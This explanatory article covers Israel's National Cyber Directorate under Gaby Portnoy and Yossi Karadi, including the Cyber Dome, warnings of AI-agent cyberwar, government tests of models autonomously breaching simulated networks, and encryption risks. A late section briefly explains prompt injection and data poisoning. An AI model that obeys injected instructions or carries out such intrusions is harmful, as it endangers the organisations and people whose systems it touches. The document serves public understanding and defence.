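# Israel's National Cyber Directorate under Gaby Portnoy and Yossi Karadi: warnings and policy on AI-enabled cyberattacks

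## The directorate, its two heads and the Cyber Dome

The Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD) defends Israel's civilian computer networks. It is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and its head reports directly to the prime minister. Gaby Portnoy ran it from February 2022 to March 2025, and Yossi Karadi succeeded him that spring. Portnoy talked about artificial intelligence mostly as a tool for defenders, especially in the Cyber Dome, a national programme that uses large data sets and AI to detect, analyse and counter attacks. Karadi talks far more about attackers. He warns about AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction) and frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). In his most extreme warnings, he describes a "digital siege", in which cyberattacks alone force a country to yield.

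### A civilian agency among intelligence services

The directorate took its present form in stages, which Chachko traces in *Persistent Aggrandizement?*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. A 2011 government resolution created a National Cyber Bureau to advise the prime minister, and a 2015 resolution added an operational authority to stop attacks as they happened. The two had overlapping jobs, and in 2018 the government merged them with the national emergency response team, CERT-IL, which takes reports of attacks around the clock.

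The directorate's most serious duty concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as electricity, water, hospitals and telecommunications. Israeli law designates a few dozen public and private organisations as critical infrastructure, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026), an audit of the state's readiness for cyber incidents before and during the war that began in October 2023. An organisation qualifies if damage to its computers could kill people, cut off a vital service or cause very great physical or economic harm. In 2017 the directorate took over responsibility for most of these organisations from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and it grades each one from 1 to 5 against hundreds of controls.

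The directorate's authority weakens quickly outside that list. Several hundred other essential organisations get guidance from cyber units in the ministries, or get none. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses get recommendations, which nearly all of them are free to ignore.

The directorate works inside Israel, while the army's cyber units and the Mossad work against foreign targets. A 2018 draft law that Chachko analyses gave the directorate the task of identifying and containing attacks inside Israel and left "handling the attacker" to other "responsible actors", presumably the army, the Mossad and the Shin Bet. The division of work with the Shin Bet is less clear, because that service also works domestically. It still guides some critical infrastructure and is responsible for senior officials' devices. When Iran-linked hackers got into the devices or accounts of former prime minister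 Naftali Bennett and of Benjamin Netanyahu's chief aide, Karadi told The Jerusalem Post that such people fell outside his jurisdiction. In 2017 the chiefs of the older services wrote to the prime minister asking him to scrap a draft cyber law that, in their view, gave the directorate sweeping powers without a clear purpose.

### Portnoy and Karadi

Both men came from military intelligence. Portnoy served 31 years in the army. According to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, he headed operations and then planning in the Intelligence Corps and commanded Unit 9900, the visual intelligence unit. He had also been chief operating officer of a technology firm, EnVizon Medical. Bennett, then prime minister, chose him in January 2022. Karadi is a reserve brigadier general. The Jerusalem Post reports that he started in March 2025, while the State Comptroller of Israel says Portnoy left in March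 and Karadi replaced him in May.

Karadi has had much better access to the prime minister than Portnoy did. Netanyahu inherited Portnoy when he returned to power in December 2022, kept him on, and rarely met him. He chose Karadi himself and sees him fairly regularly. That access matters a good deal because the agency gets most of its results by persuasion.

The directorate's heads made a habit of public alarm before Portnoy and Karadi. Yigal Unna, an earlier head, warned in 2020 that "cyber winter is coming". Such warnings are partly the job, since the directorate may be able to frighten organisations into fixing their defences when it cannot order them to. They also help the case for a cyber law, which successive heads have wanted. When Portnoy briefed ministers in June 2023, he presented the growth in attacks together with the need for legislation. A warning that serves the agency's interests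 can still be right, but it needs support from outside the agency.

### The plan for the Cyber Dome

Portnoy announced the Cyber Dome on 28 June 2022 in his first public speech as head, at Cyber Week, an annual conference at Tel Aviv University. The name comes from Iron Dome, the system that shoots down rockets. According to IsraelDefense's *Israel is promoting “national Cyber Dome,” says cyber chief* (2022), he promised to "synchronize nation-level real-time detection, analysis, and mitigation of threats". He also wanted to offer the protections used for critical infrastructure to many more organisations.

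The speech gave few engineering details, which Portnoy and his staff filled in over the next three years.

1. **Pooling.** Israel's defences had long been "local efforts that were not connected", Aviram Atzaba, the directorate's head of international cooperation, told Vardi (2024), in *Israel builds 'cyber dome' against Iran's hackers*. An attacker who tried one trick on a bank, a clinic and a water company might leave a trace in each, with nobody placed to compare them. The Dome feeds all sources into one large pool of data. Portnoy told The Jerusalem Post that the directorate sees technical logs without the content behind them, much as one can see that a street is full of cars without seeing who is in them.

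2. **Detection.** Scanners search Israeli networks continuously for weak points and tell the owners how to fix them, which can happen before anyone attacks. Other software looks for signs of an attack under way. The Week's *How Israel is planning for hybrid wars of the future* (2023), a colourful piece of reportage, describes CERT-IL control rooms in Beersheba where people watch live data on one side while machine learning, software that picks up patterns from data, searches for anomalies on the other.

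3. **Analysis.** The directorate has to work out whether an oddity in one network belongs to a campaign against many. Here it leans on what Portnoy called the "orchestra": military intelligence, the army's cyber defenders, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, whose alerts it combines with its own.

4. **Response.** The shared picture is supposed to allow one coordinated national response. Portnoy's aim was to find a threat inside an organisation's network and stop it automatically, using several layers of tools, as Israeli air defence uses different interceptors for different missiles.

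The comparison with Iron Dome makes the Cyber Dome sound more capable than it is. The army owns Iron Dome's interceptors and fires them into open sky, but the Cyber Dome has to act inside other people's networks, using logs they supply. The directorate has few powers to make them cooperate.

A national defence system that can act automatically on many networks might also do widespread damage by mistake. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million machines worldwide and temporarily shut down 14 Israeli hospitals and four major banks. Portnoy cited the episode in The Jerusalem Post to illustrate what a mass attack might do to Israel. It illustrates the risk of automatic defence equally well, but he did not discuss that risk.

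### What existed by 2025

There is no clear public date on which the Dome became operational. In May 2024 Atzaba described the data pool and the scanners in the present tense, but he also said the directorate was still developing the system. That June Portnoy listed the Dome and Crystal Ball among his wartime technology projects. Israel National News quotes him on another project still in development, CyberShield, which was to provide cloud-based monitoring centres for whole sectors and single organisations.

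The directorate's national strategy of February 2025 presents the cyber dome as a goal still to be achieved (objective 4.2). Shay Shabtai, who advised the directorate on the strategy, listed the dome among the phrases that needed clarifying before anyone could set priorities in his *Analysis and Recommendations for Israel’s New National Cyber Strategy* (BESA Center, 2025). Even in his exit interview, Portnoy described automatic detection and blocking as something "we should" do.

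The most widely repeated figure for the directorate's results was its own count of about 1,500 attacks stopped in a year. The figure comes from the June 2022 conference at which Portnoy announced the Dome, so it covers the year before the programme and cannot be evidence for it. Atzaba later gave Vardi another of the directorate's own counts, around 800 significant attacks thwarted between October 2023 and May 2024.

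The meaning of "thwarted" in these totals is unclear. Atzaba conceded that some attacks had succeeded, including one on a hospital in Safed in which hackers stole patient data. The next month Portnoy spoke of the "thwarted attack on Ziv Hospital in Safed". He may have meant a different attempt, since Ziv faced many, or he may have meant that the hospital kept running despite the theft. If the totals count data thefts as thwarted attacks, they overstate how well the defences worked.

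The better evidence that the Cyber Dome works is that no cyberattack significantly harmed the Israeli economy between October 2023 and June 2025. The State Comptroller of Israel accepts this, relying on statements from the directorate and the Shin Bet. Portnoy was proud of it, with some reason, since by his account the threat had tripled while his staff and resources stayed the same. But the result also reflects the rest of the country's defences and the skill of the attackers, so it doesn't show how much the Dome contributed. The directorate also publishes no figures for its staff, budget or computing resources that would show how large the programme was.

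The State Comptroller of Israel's audit found weaknesses in capabilities that a Cyber Dome would need. When the war began, the directorate had no uniform measurement of how well each sector of the economy was protected, although a 2015 government resolution required it to maintain a current national picture. The directorate replied that a later survey drew a relatively high response and showed trends in some sectors, but did not give a full picture of all of them. The auditors also found pre-war gaps in the national infrastructure for detecting incidents, only some of which had since been dealt with. The published text gives no details, because a Knesset subcommittee withheld parts of the audit on security grounds.

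The directorate's records on hundreds of potentially damaging incidents in the first seven months of the war lacked information that investigators needed to learn from them. This is hard to reconcile with a system meant first of all to provide a view of the big picture. In October 2024, Portnoy reported within the government that cyber protection across the economy was still insufficient, according to The Jerusalem Post's coverage of the audit.

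There are signs that detection improved afterwards. In 2025 the directorate sent organisations 2,304 targeted warnings of attempted attacks, nearly 350% more than the year before, according to CTech's *Israel’s cyber front intensifies as attack attempts and alerts soar*. Some recipients did not know they were being attacked. The count is again the directorate's own, and the open war with Iran that year would have led to more warnings even if the system had not changed. Karadi has since presented a multi-year plan built on cloud security, AI in cyber defence and readiness for quantum computing. The Jerusalem Post reports that the plan includes "national defensive platforms", which sounds like a continuation of the same work.

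### Portnoy's view of the threat

Portnoy saw Iran as the main threat. In 2022 he called it Israel's "dominant rival" in cyberspace, together with Hezbollah and Hamas, though he noted that criminal groups and private individuals had also become active. The war reinforced this view. At the Cybertech conference in April 2024 he warned of more intense attacks, closer cooperation between Iran and its proxies (notably Hezbollah), and larger and more sophisticated influence campaigns. *Israel Cyber Chief on the Cyber Dimension of the Swords of Iron* (Kogosowski, 2024) reports that he also showed the names and photographs of six members of Black Shadow, a hacking group he tied to Iran's intelligence ministry.

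By the time he left, Portnoy was describing Iran's agencies and Hezbollah as close to a single enemy. He told The Jerusalem Post that Iran's intelligence ministry and its Revolutionary Guards had stopped fighting each other and were working together, and that Hezbollah had become "completely integrated" with Iran's attack infrastructure, choosing targets and sharing capabilities. He also said Iran had doubled its investment in cyber weapons in 18 months. These are intelligence judgements, and outsiders can check very little of them.

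Portnoy's answer was to share information more widely. Israel and the United Arab Emirates had taken over a platform that began as a White House initiative under President Biden, and the number of countries actively sharing information on it had risen from 13 to 33. He hoped that democracies would eventually build their own cyber domes and link them. He gave no figure for attacks that the sharing had stopped, and he still described the platform as something "we are building".

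He did not rate Iran among the top cyber powers. Russia had given it some training, he said, but not the means for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that have no fix yet. That was reassuring as long as a country like Iran needed outside help to get those means. A year later, Karadi told The Jerusalem Post that AI let attackers find new flaws much faster, which would make such help less necessary.

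Portnoy said little in public about attackers' use of AI. In his 2022 speech he described AI as a tool for defence, and he did not include it among the three developments he named in 2024. In his exit interview he made one general remark, that AI "helps both the attackers and the defenders improve", and briefly mentioned its use in social media campaigns around the Hamas attack of 7 October. His best opportunity to address the subject was the June 2023 meeting with ministers, which Netanyahu convened specifically on cyber and AI. The account of the briefing by Israel's State Comptroller includes the state of each sector's defences, a 2.5-fold growth in attempted attacks and the case for a cyber law, but mentions AI only in the stated subject of the meeting.

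The 2025 strategy, which runs to 2028, was Portnoy's last major policy. Its 2017 predecessor had treated cyber technology as a source of national growth and strength, while the new one concentrates on securing the country. Its aims include zero significant damage to critical infrastructure and a clear statement against paying ransoms. Shabtai's BESA Center analysis cites more than a dozen of the strategy's objectives by number and faults it for overlooking quantum computing, but does not discuss AI. This may reflect Shabtai's interests as much as the strategy's contents. It would be rash to conclude that the Hebrew document ignores AI, particularly since one of its objectives is the Cyber Dome, which Portnoy had presented from the start as an AI project.

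## Karadi's warning of a war fought by AI agents

In November 2025 Karadi said at AI Week, an Israeli conference, that "we are moments before the first real cyberwar". He repeated the prediction at three more conferences over the following year and kept adding to it. He was making two separate claims, that AI agents will carry out the attacks and that cyberattacks can defeat a country without tanks or missiles. At the end of 2026, the first claim looks much stronger than it did when he made it, but the second looks little stronger.

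### The speeches

According to Calcalist's *We are moments before the first real cyberwar*, Karadi said at AI Week that AI and cyber security meet at three levels. At the first, defenders use AI to do their existing work faster. He said Israel already had systems that could link nine separate attacks to the same source, which is similar to what Portnoy had planned for the Cyber Dome. At the second, defenders also have to protect AI systems themselves, because an attacker who corrupts a model's data or tampers with its algorithm can change its answers without anyone noticing. At the third and most advanced level, AI is used against AI, with autonomous agents on both sides.

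He placed this last level in a history of four generations of warfare: guns, planes and tanks; cyberattacks with physical effects; today's hybrid wars, which mix the two; and a coming war in which nobody fires a shot. When the interviewer asked whether humans would drop out of the fighting, Karadi said yes, then said a moment later that he still saw humans leading the campaign.

Karadi introduced the term "digital siege" at Cyber Week on 9 December 2025. The cases he described there, as reported in Ynet's *One click can bring down a country*, came from the conflict with Iran, and none involved an AI agent. He said an Iranian team had attacked Shamir Medical Center on Yom Kippur under the name of Qilin, a ransomware gang. During the 12-day war of June 2025, as a missile was fired at the Weizmann Institute, hackers broke into its security cameras to film the impact. He also counted 1,200 influence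 campaigns in that war, though The Jerusalem Post describes the same 1,200 as social engineering operations, which trick people into giving hackers access.

Karadi made AI agents central to his warning at the Cybertech conference on 27 January 2026. Wrobel (2026), in *Fought without a single bullet*, quotes him as saying that the first war driven by AI agents "won't begin with a siren", but with disruption to services, decision-making and daily life. In the same speech, he promoted a draft Cyber Security Law, published a few days earlier, that would make voluntary security standards mandatory for essential organisations.

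### How a digital siege would work

Karadi gives no timetable for the failures, but his speeches together suggest a rough sequence. AI systems scan a country's networks around the clock, find weak points and adapt their malware to the defences they meet. Then, as he described in the December speech, power stations shut down, traffic lights stop working, communications collapse and water becomes contaminated. A power failure is the natural first step, since traffic lights go out with it, and phone networks and water pumps last only as long as their backup supply. Contaminating the water would take a separate attack on the treatment controls. Iran tried something like this in 2020, when hackers attempted to change the chlorine levels in Israel's water.

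Meanwhile, with communications failing, the government has to make decisions about events that may "begin and end without human visibility". The attacker can keep hurting civilians for as long as it likes and offers only one way to end the harm, so the country surrenders.

A siege by cyberattack would be hard to sustain, because engineers repair the damage. Ukraine did not surrender when Russian hackers cut the power to hundreds of thousands of homes in December 2015. Attackers also tend to lose their secret ways into a network once they use them, because defenders then know where to look.

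A war without a single shot also requires a victim that cannot or will not respond with military force. Israel said in March 2026 that it had bombed an Iranian cyberwarfare centre. Karadi said that Iranian hacking tended to fall when the bombing intensified, because operatives found it harder to reach their computers, according to Nextgov's *Iran's hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel's top cyberdefense official says*.

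Karadi would probably reply that the victim may not know whom to bomb. He told Nextgov that anyone can deny a cyberattack, and that most of the coming fight would be "against ghosts". But an attacker that wants a surrender has to tell the victim whom to surrender to, so deniable attacks work much better for harassment than for conquest. The siege is most plausible when the attacker is too dangerous to bomb, such as Russia or China, but nearly all of Karadi's Israeli examples concern Iran.

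### Attrition and a million robots

Karadi addressed the first of these problems in his speech at Cyber Week on 10 November 2026. Israel National News reports that he described a new war of attrition, in which the enemy does not have to win with one attack. A country may gradually wear down if it cannot recover as fast as its enemies attack.

This is a better argument than the original siege scenario because it doesn't depend on a single decisive attack, and AI agents could plausibly raise the rate of attack at little cost. The directorate could also test it by recording how long Israeli organisations take to recover and whether that time is growing, but its headline numbers are counts of attacks and warnings.

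In the same speech, Karadi said that Iran was developing an AI-based capability for cyberattacks that could harm countries around the world, and he compared it to the Iranian nuclear programme. The Yeshiva World's *CYBER WARNING* reports him saying that Iran was trying to "acquire" AI tools, which is different and much easier. The nuclear comparison is poor in this respect, because Iran needs centrifuges and years of work to enrich uranium but can download a capable AI model.

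Karadi ended by bringing on stage a humanoid robot called Roberta, from Professor Yuval Elovici's laboratory. He asked the audience to imagine a million robots from one manufacturer, working in dozens of countries, all doing the same dangerous thing at once because of an update or a cyberattack. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused damage in a similar way, by reaching many computers at once, though no attacker was involved.

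A smaller attack of this kind caused physical damage in France a month before the speech. On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). This caused fires, ruined equipment and led to food losses in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on 9 November, the day before Karadi spoke. The attack was frightening, but it did not come close to making France yield.

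### Whether AI favours the attacker

Karadi expects things to get worse mainly because he thinks attackers have an easier task than defenders. An attacker needs only one model, one target and one moment, while a national defender has to comply with regulations and protect many organisations around the clock against attacks built with many different models. He made a similar point to Nextgov in May 2026, when he called the new models the "main threat" in cyber security.

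The asymmetry is older than AI, so it supports the warning only if AI makes it worse. There are two good reasons to think it does. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to install and test it in thousands of places. AI also reduces the time and money needed to acquire specialist knowledge. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026), Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty says the company took 28 minutes and spent about $6 to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment, the kind hit in the recent attacks.

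Defenders have advantages too. An intruder usually has to get through many steps unnoticed, and the defender may need to catch only one. A software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Defenders have also had first use of some of the strongest tools. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model line with strong hacking ability, to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In May, Karadi was still trying to get access for Israel.

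The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, has published an estimate of this head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best models anyone could download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Whether attackers gain more from AI depends largely on how defenders use those months. This is a worry in Israel, where the directorate can give orders to only a few organisations. Karadi's argument is strong as a point about slow adoption but weaker as a general rule about AI.

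### What happened in Israel

In his most quoted statistic, Karadi said in January 2026 that the directorate had handled more than 26,000 cyberattacks in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. He didn't say how many involved AI, so the figure does not show that AI caused the increase. The June war is an obvious alternative explanation.

It is also unclear what the total includes. Wrobel calls them cyberattacks and The Jerusalem Post calls them serious incidents, but Karadi's remark that most of the "attempts" were detected and prevented suggests that many failed. The Jerusalem Post understood that about two-thirds did no damage and that the rest mostly harmed data. Attackers most often targeted the finance, government and digital services sectors, rather than the power and water systems they would need to hit to impose a siege.

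Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told Wrobel that probably 95% of the cyberwarfare activity was linked to Iran. The attackers wanted to steal and leak information to show Israelis that their government could not protect them. This attempt to wear down public confidence fits Karadi's idea of attrition, but hackers were doing it long before they had AI agents.

When Nextgov asked Karadi about Iran in May 2026, he described it using AI to improve the Hebrew in text messages to Israelis. Iran had sent hundreds of thousands of these messages during the war that began in late February. Some falsely said that the bomb shelters were closed, and others tried to recruit people to supply intelligence. Bad Hebrew had once given such messages away. A convincing lie about a bomb shelter could kill someone, but this use of AI is still far from an autonomous attack on a power station.

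The 2026 war was also the best test so far of the siege scenario, because Iran was under bombardment and had every reason to use whatever cyber capabilities it had. According to Israel National News, Karadi said on 10 September that no critical infrastructure had been harmed since June 2025, although attacks had doubled even on the last day of one Israeli operation. In late November he told The Jerusalem Post, in *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI*, that attackers had tried to reach industrial controllers in Israel and had succeeded only against smaller organisations and individuals. These claims come from the directorate itself, though it would be hard to hide a blackout.

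Karadi tells his staff every morning that the enemy failed yesterday and might succeed tomorrow. That is a sensible attitude for the head of a defence agency, but it can't be disproved as a forecast. A year of war with Iran is considerable evidence against a timescale of "moments".

### The 27 seconds

Avraham Zarok, who heads the directorate's technology division, gave more specific evidence on 10 September 2026, at a meeting Karadi had called with leaders of the Israeli cyber industry. Zarok said that breakout time, the time between an attacker's first entry into a network and the spread to other machines in it, had fallen to about 27 seconds in scenarios the directorate had looked at. He also said AI tools had completed 28 of the 32 steps of an advanced attack without human help. Israel National News gives no source for either figure.

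The first figure almost certainly comes from CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026), which gives 27 seconds as the fastest breakout observed in 2025. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes. Zarok's figure is therefore a record, and it seems to describe one real intrusion, although the word "scenarios" makes it sound like a test result.

A fast breakout does not prove AI was involved, since an ordinary script can also spread through a badly protected network in seconds. The average breakout time would have served Zarok's purpose nearly as well. A security team that needs half an hour to notice an alert, find the right person and get permission to disconnect a server is already too late against a typical criminal gang.

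### The 28 steps

The second figure closely matches a result from "The Last Ones", a test AISI built to see how far an AI model can get through an attack on a company network by itself. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the American government's AI testing centre, found that the most capable American models reached 28.5 of the test's 32 steps on average. Zarok was probably referring to this test, since the number of steps is the same and the score is nearly the same.

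The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. The model starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, the full attack begins with reconnaissance and attacks on web applications, followed by stealing passwords and other credentials, moving between machines, reverse-engineering software, corrupting the system that builds the company's software, and finally copying out the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so completing 28 of the 32 steps does not mean that the AI did seven-eighths of the work.

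The test shows that a model can plan and carry out a long chain of different hacking tasks without human help. It cannot show how often the model would succeed against a real company, because nobody defends the simulated network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which the public cannot do. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

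Zarok's figure was also out of date and understated what models could do. An average of 28 steps does not show whether a model finished any of its runs, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had already reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. AISI also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could do alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

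By December some of the objections to the test were much weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted route. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, again with their safeguards off. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

Iran cannot simply switch off OpenAI's safeguards, but it can use models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer has since released it for download, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On this evidence, Karadi was right that autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks are coming within reach of states like Iran.

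### What Iran does with AI

The public evidence on Iran mostly shows people using AI as an assistant. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, which describes an Iran-linked account that used Claude to track American warships. Ynet's *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* (2026) reports that the group behind the account combined ship and aircraft tracking signals, military photographs and commercial satellite images. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that the group also compiled "targeting handbooks" and listed known flaws in ships' satellite terminals. Anthropic could not tell whether Iran used any of this in an operation.

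Listing known flaws is useful to an attacker, but it is far from finding new ones or breaking into a ship. However, Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. A group running a downloaded model on its own servers would not appear in such a report, so the absence of more advanced Iranian attacks from the report is weak evidence that there were none.

The security company Recorded Future found signs of a more serious effort that autumn by a group it calls GreenJuliett, also known as CyberAv3ngers. The group attacks industrial controllers and is probably part of the unit that France blamed for the supermarket attack. In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group for using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write hacking scripts. By late 2026, Sabin reports, the group appeared to have built a gateway to several AI models into its own systems, and servers probably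 belonging to it were communicating with others that hosted Claude. Between August and October, its systems also probed or tried to break through firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, including Israel.

Recorded Future did not establish that AI played any part in the refrigeration attacks, and it did not independently link the group's servers to the attacks. According to IntelFusions, Recorded Future also found that the number of servers running ARTEX, a free AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself, had doubled in a month to nearly 3,000. The increase suggests that the tools are spreading, but the count does not identify their users or targets.

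Only one public claim about Iran comes close to describing the autonomous attackers Karadi warned of. Shalev Hulio, chief executive of the Israeli security company Dream, said at the November Cyber Week that Iranian hackers were using AI to find flaws for zero-day attacks and to move through networks autonomously. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is supercharging Iran's cyber threat, Dream CEO Shalev Hulio warns* includes no cases or data to support this, and Hulio's company sells protection against such attacks. He may be right, given what the models can now do in tests, but it would take a published example to confirm it.

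Tufts, whose company also sells protection, thinks politics explains more of the recent growth in industrial hacking than AI does. He told Sabin that Iran's hackers have "taken the gloves off".

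## The 2026 letter to chief executives and the directorate's advice on AI security

In spring 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, Karadi wrote to the chief executives and boards of Israeli organisations. Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos, and OpenAI had restricted its similar model, GPT-5.4 Cyber, in much the same way. Karadi wanted managers to prepare for such models becoming widely available.

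According to CTech's *Israel warns CEOs*, he wrote that the new models had "broken the complexity barrier" because they could quickly find many flaws and carry out every stage of an attack by themselves. He concluded that organisations of any size were now potential targets, since automated attackers would go straight to the weakest point.

AISI's tests that spring supported the claim about capability, at least for networks that nobody was defending. Criminals had attacked small businesses for years, but mostly with simple methods that worked on thousands of victims at once. The claim about targets concerns skilled intruders, who had to choose where to spend days of work and rarely found a small company worth the trouble. Small companies lose that protection if an AI agent can do the same work for a few dollars.

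### What the letter recommends

The most direct answer to a faster attacker is to install security updates sooner, as the letter advises. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't updated. A model that is good at finding flaws is also good at working them out from a fix, so waiting becomes riskier. Fast updating doesn't stop zero-day attacks, and a faulty update can crash computers, as CrowdStrike's did. Organisations can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and the rest soon afterwards.

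The letter also recommends AI-based security tools, including AI agents that help develop and maintain software. The directorate called machine-driven defence "the only effective way" to counter machine-driven attacks. Defenders do need automation to catch an intruder who spreads within minutes, but the claim is exaggerated, because some defences work however fast the attack is. For example, if a receptionist's account has no access to the payroll server, an intruder who steals the account can't use it to reach the server directly.

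That is why some long-standing advice in the letter still matters. Restricted permissions limit how far an intruder can go. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. But it does little against an attacker who exploits a software flaw, and the letter was mainly concerned with such flaws.

Security teams have also long known that they should keep a map of their systems and suppliers, but many keep a poor one because the work is tedious. An organisation can't update a server it has forgotten about. Attackers used to overlook such servers too, but an agent that scans continuously is much more likely to find them.

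The letter asks managers to discuss what a cyberattack would do to the business, update their emergency scenarios and practise with simulated attacks. This is also standard advice, but faster attacks give a new reason to follow it. If an attack takes minutes and only the chief executive can approve shutting down the main system, the chief executive has to decide in advance when to do so.

Finally, the letter tells organisations to assume that someone has already broken in or will, and to make sure critical operations can continue under attack. This is probably its best advice, because it doesn't depend on guessing how good attackers will become. A hospital that can admit patients on paper and restore its records from a disconnected backup is better off against any attacker. Quick recovery is also the best defence against the war of attrition that Karadi described in November.

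The letter warns organisations of every size, but most of these measures suit those with a board, a security team and a budget. A dental clinic with six employees is not going to run attack simulations. It would get more from automatic updates, multi-factor authentication, an offline backup and a competent IT supplier.

### Securing the AI itself

An AI agent that can change code or install updates is also a valuable target for hijacking. Karadi had said at AI Week that defenders must protect AI systems as well as use them. In November 2023 the directorate had co-signed detailed advice on how to do this, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, with agencies from 17 other countries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American civilian cyber agency, CISA, led the work.

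The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

1. **Design.** Developers work out how someone might attack the system, and weigh security alongside performance when they choose a model.
2. **Development.** They check the suppliers of their software, models and data, and keep records of where everything came from so that they can notice tampering.
3. **Deployment.** They protect the model from theft, test its security before release and plan for incidents.
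4. **Operation.** They monitor the system's inputs and behaviour, and treat each update with care because it may change how the model behaves.

Much of this is ordinary software security, but AI adds some new attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. The guidelines advise developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger in other systems, with safeguards outside the model if necessary.

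This advice conflicts somewhat with the letter's call for defence at machine speed, because every check takes time. One sensible compromise is to let an agent disconnect a single laptop without approval, since that is easy to undo, but to require a person's approval before it disconnects a whole hospital.

The guidelines are voluntary, and they deliberately give users few responsibilities. Most customers can't inspect a model, so the guidelines make the provider responsible for customers' security. The provider should tell customers which precautions they have to take themselves and where their data may go. A company that builds a product on someone else's model also counts as a provider, so the guidelines cover many software firms.

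### The December warning about encryption

On 6 December 2026, Karadi said that the internet as we know it is no longer secure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's cyber chief warns internet security at risk*. He said the whole country must adopt post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, as fast as possible.

The words "no longer secure" are the newspaper's paraphrase of a much milder announcement by the directorate. Globes' *National Cyber Directorate urges adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) quotes the directorate as saying that recent developments "could" make threats to current encryption arrive sooner. The directorate also stressed that there was no evidence of an immediate and widespread threat.

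The developments took place in the United States, where three agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Anthropic and OpenAI then said they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models.

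The agencies did not name the affected systems, but Globes explains the general worry using two of the most common methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Both depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. With RSA, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who recovered the two primes could work out the secret key, but for a product of more than 600 digits, known methods would take an ordinary computer far too long. Elliptic curve cryptography uses a different calculation that is also very hard to reverse.

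In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could reverse both calculations quickly. Such a machine may still be five or more years away, according to The Jerusalem Post. But reversing them is hard for ordinary computers only with the methods people know, and AI might find a better one. Unlike a quantum computer, which is expensive and hard to build, a new method could spread as soon as it leaked and run on machines that attackers already own.

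The change is also urgent because attackers can steal encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, then some secrets will come out too early if *x* + *y* > *z*. For example, if medical records must stay private for 20 years and the move takes five, the old encryption has to last 25 years. AI may shorten *z*, and an organisation can control little except *y*.

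Eight technology companies backed the American advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Making such a statement takes little effort, but Anthropic and OpenAI also moved the upgrade of their own systems forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027 and restricted access to cryptographic research, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). The two companies know what the discoveries are, so their hurry is better evidence of a real problem than anything in the public statements.

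Post-quantum encryption may have weaknesses of its own. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard. Their attack recovered a secret key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. SIKE was not one of the three standards that the American standards institute, NIST, published in August 2024. The attack is still a good reason to build systems in which engineers can easily replace one encryption method with another, and to combine old and new encryption where possible, so that an attacker has to break both.

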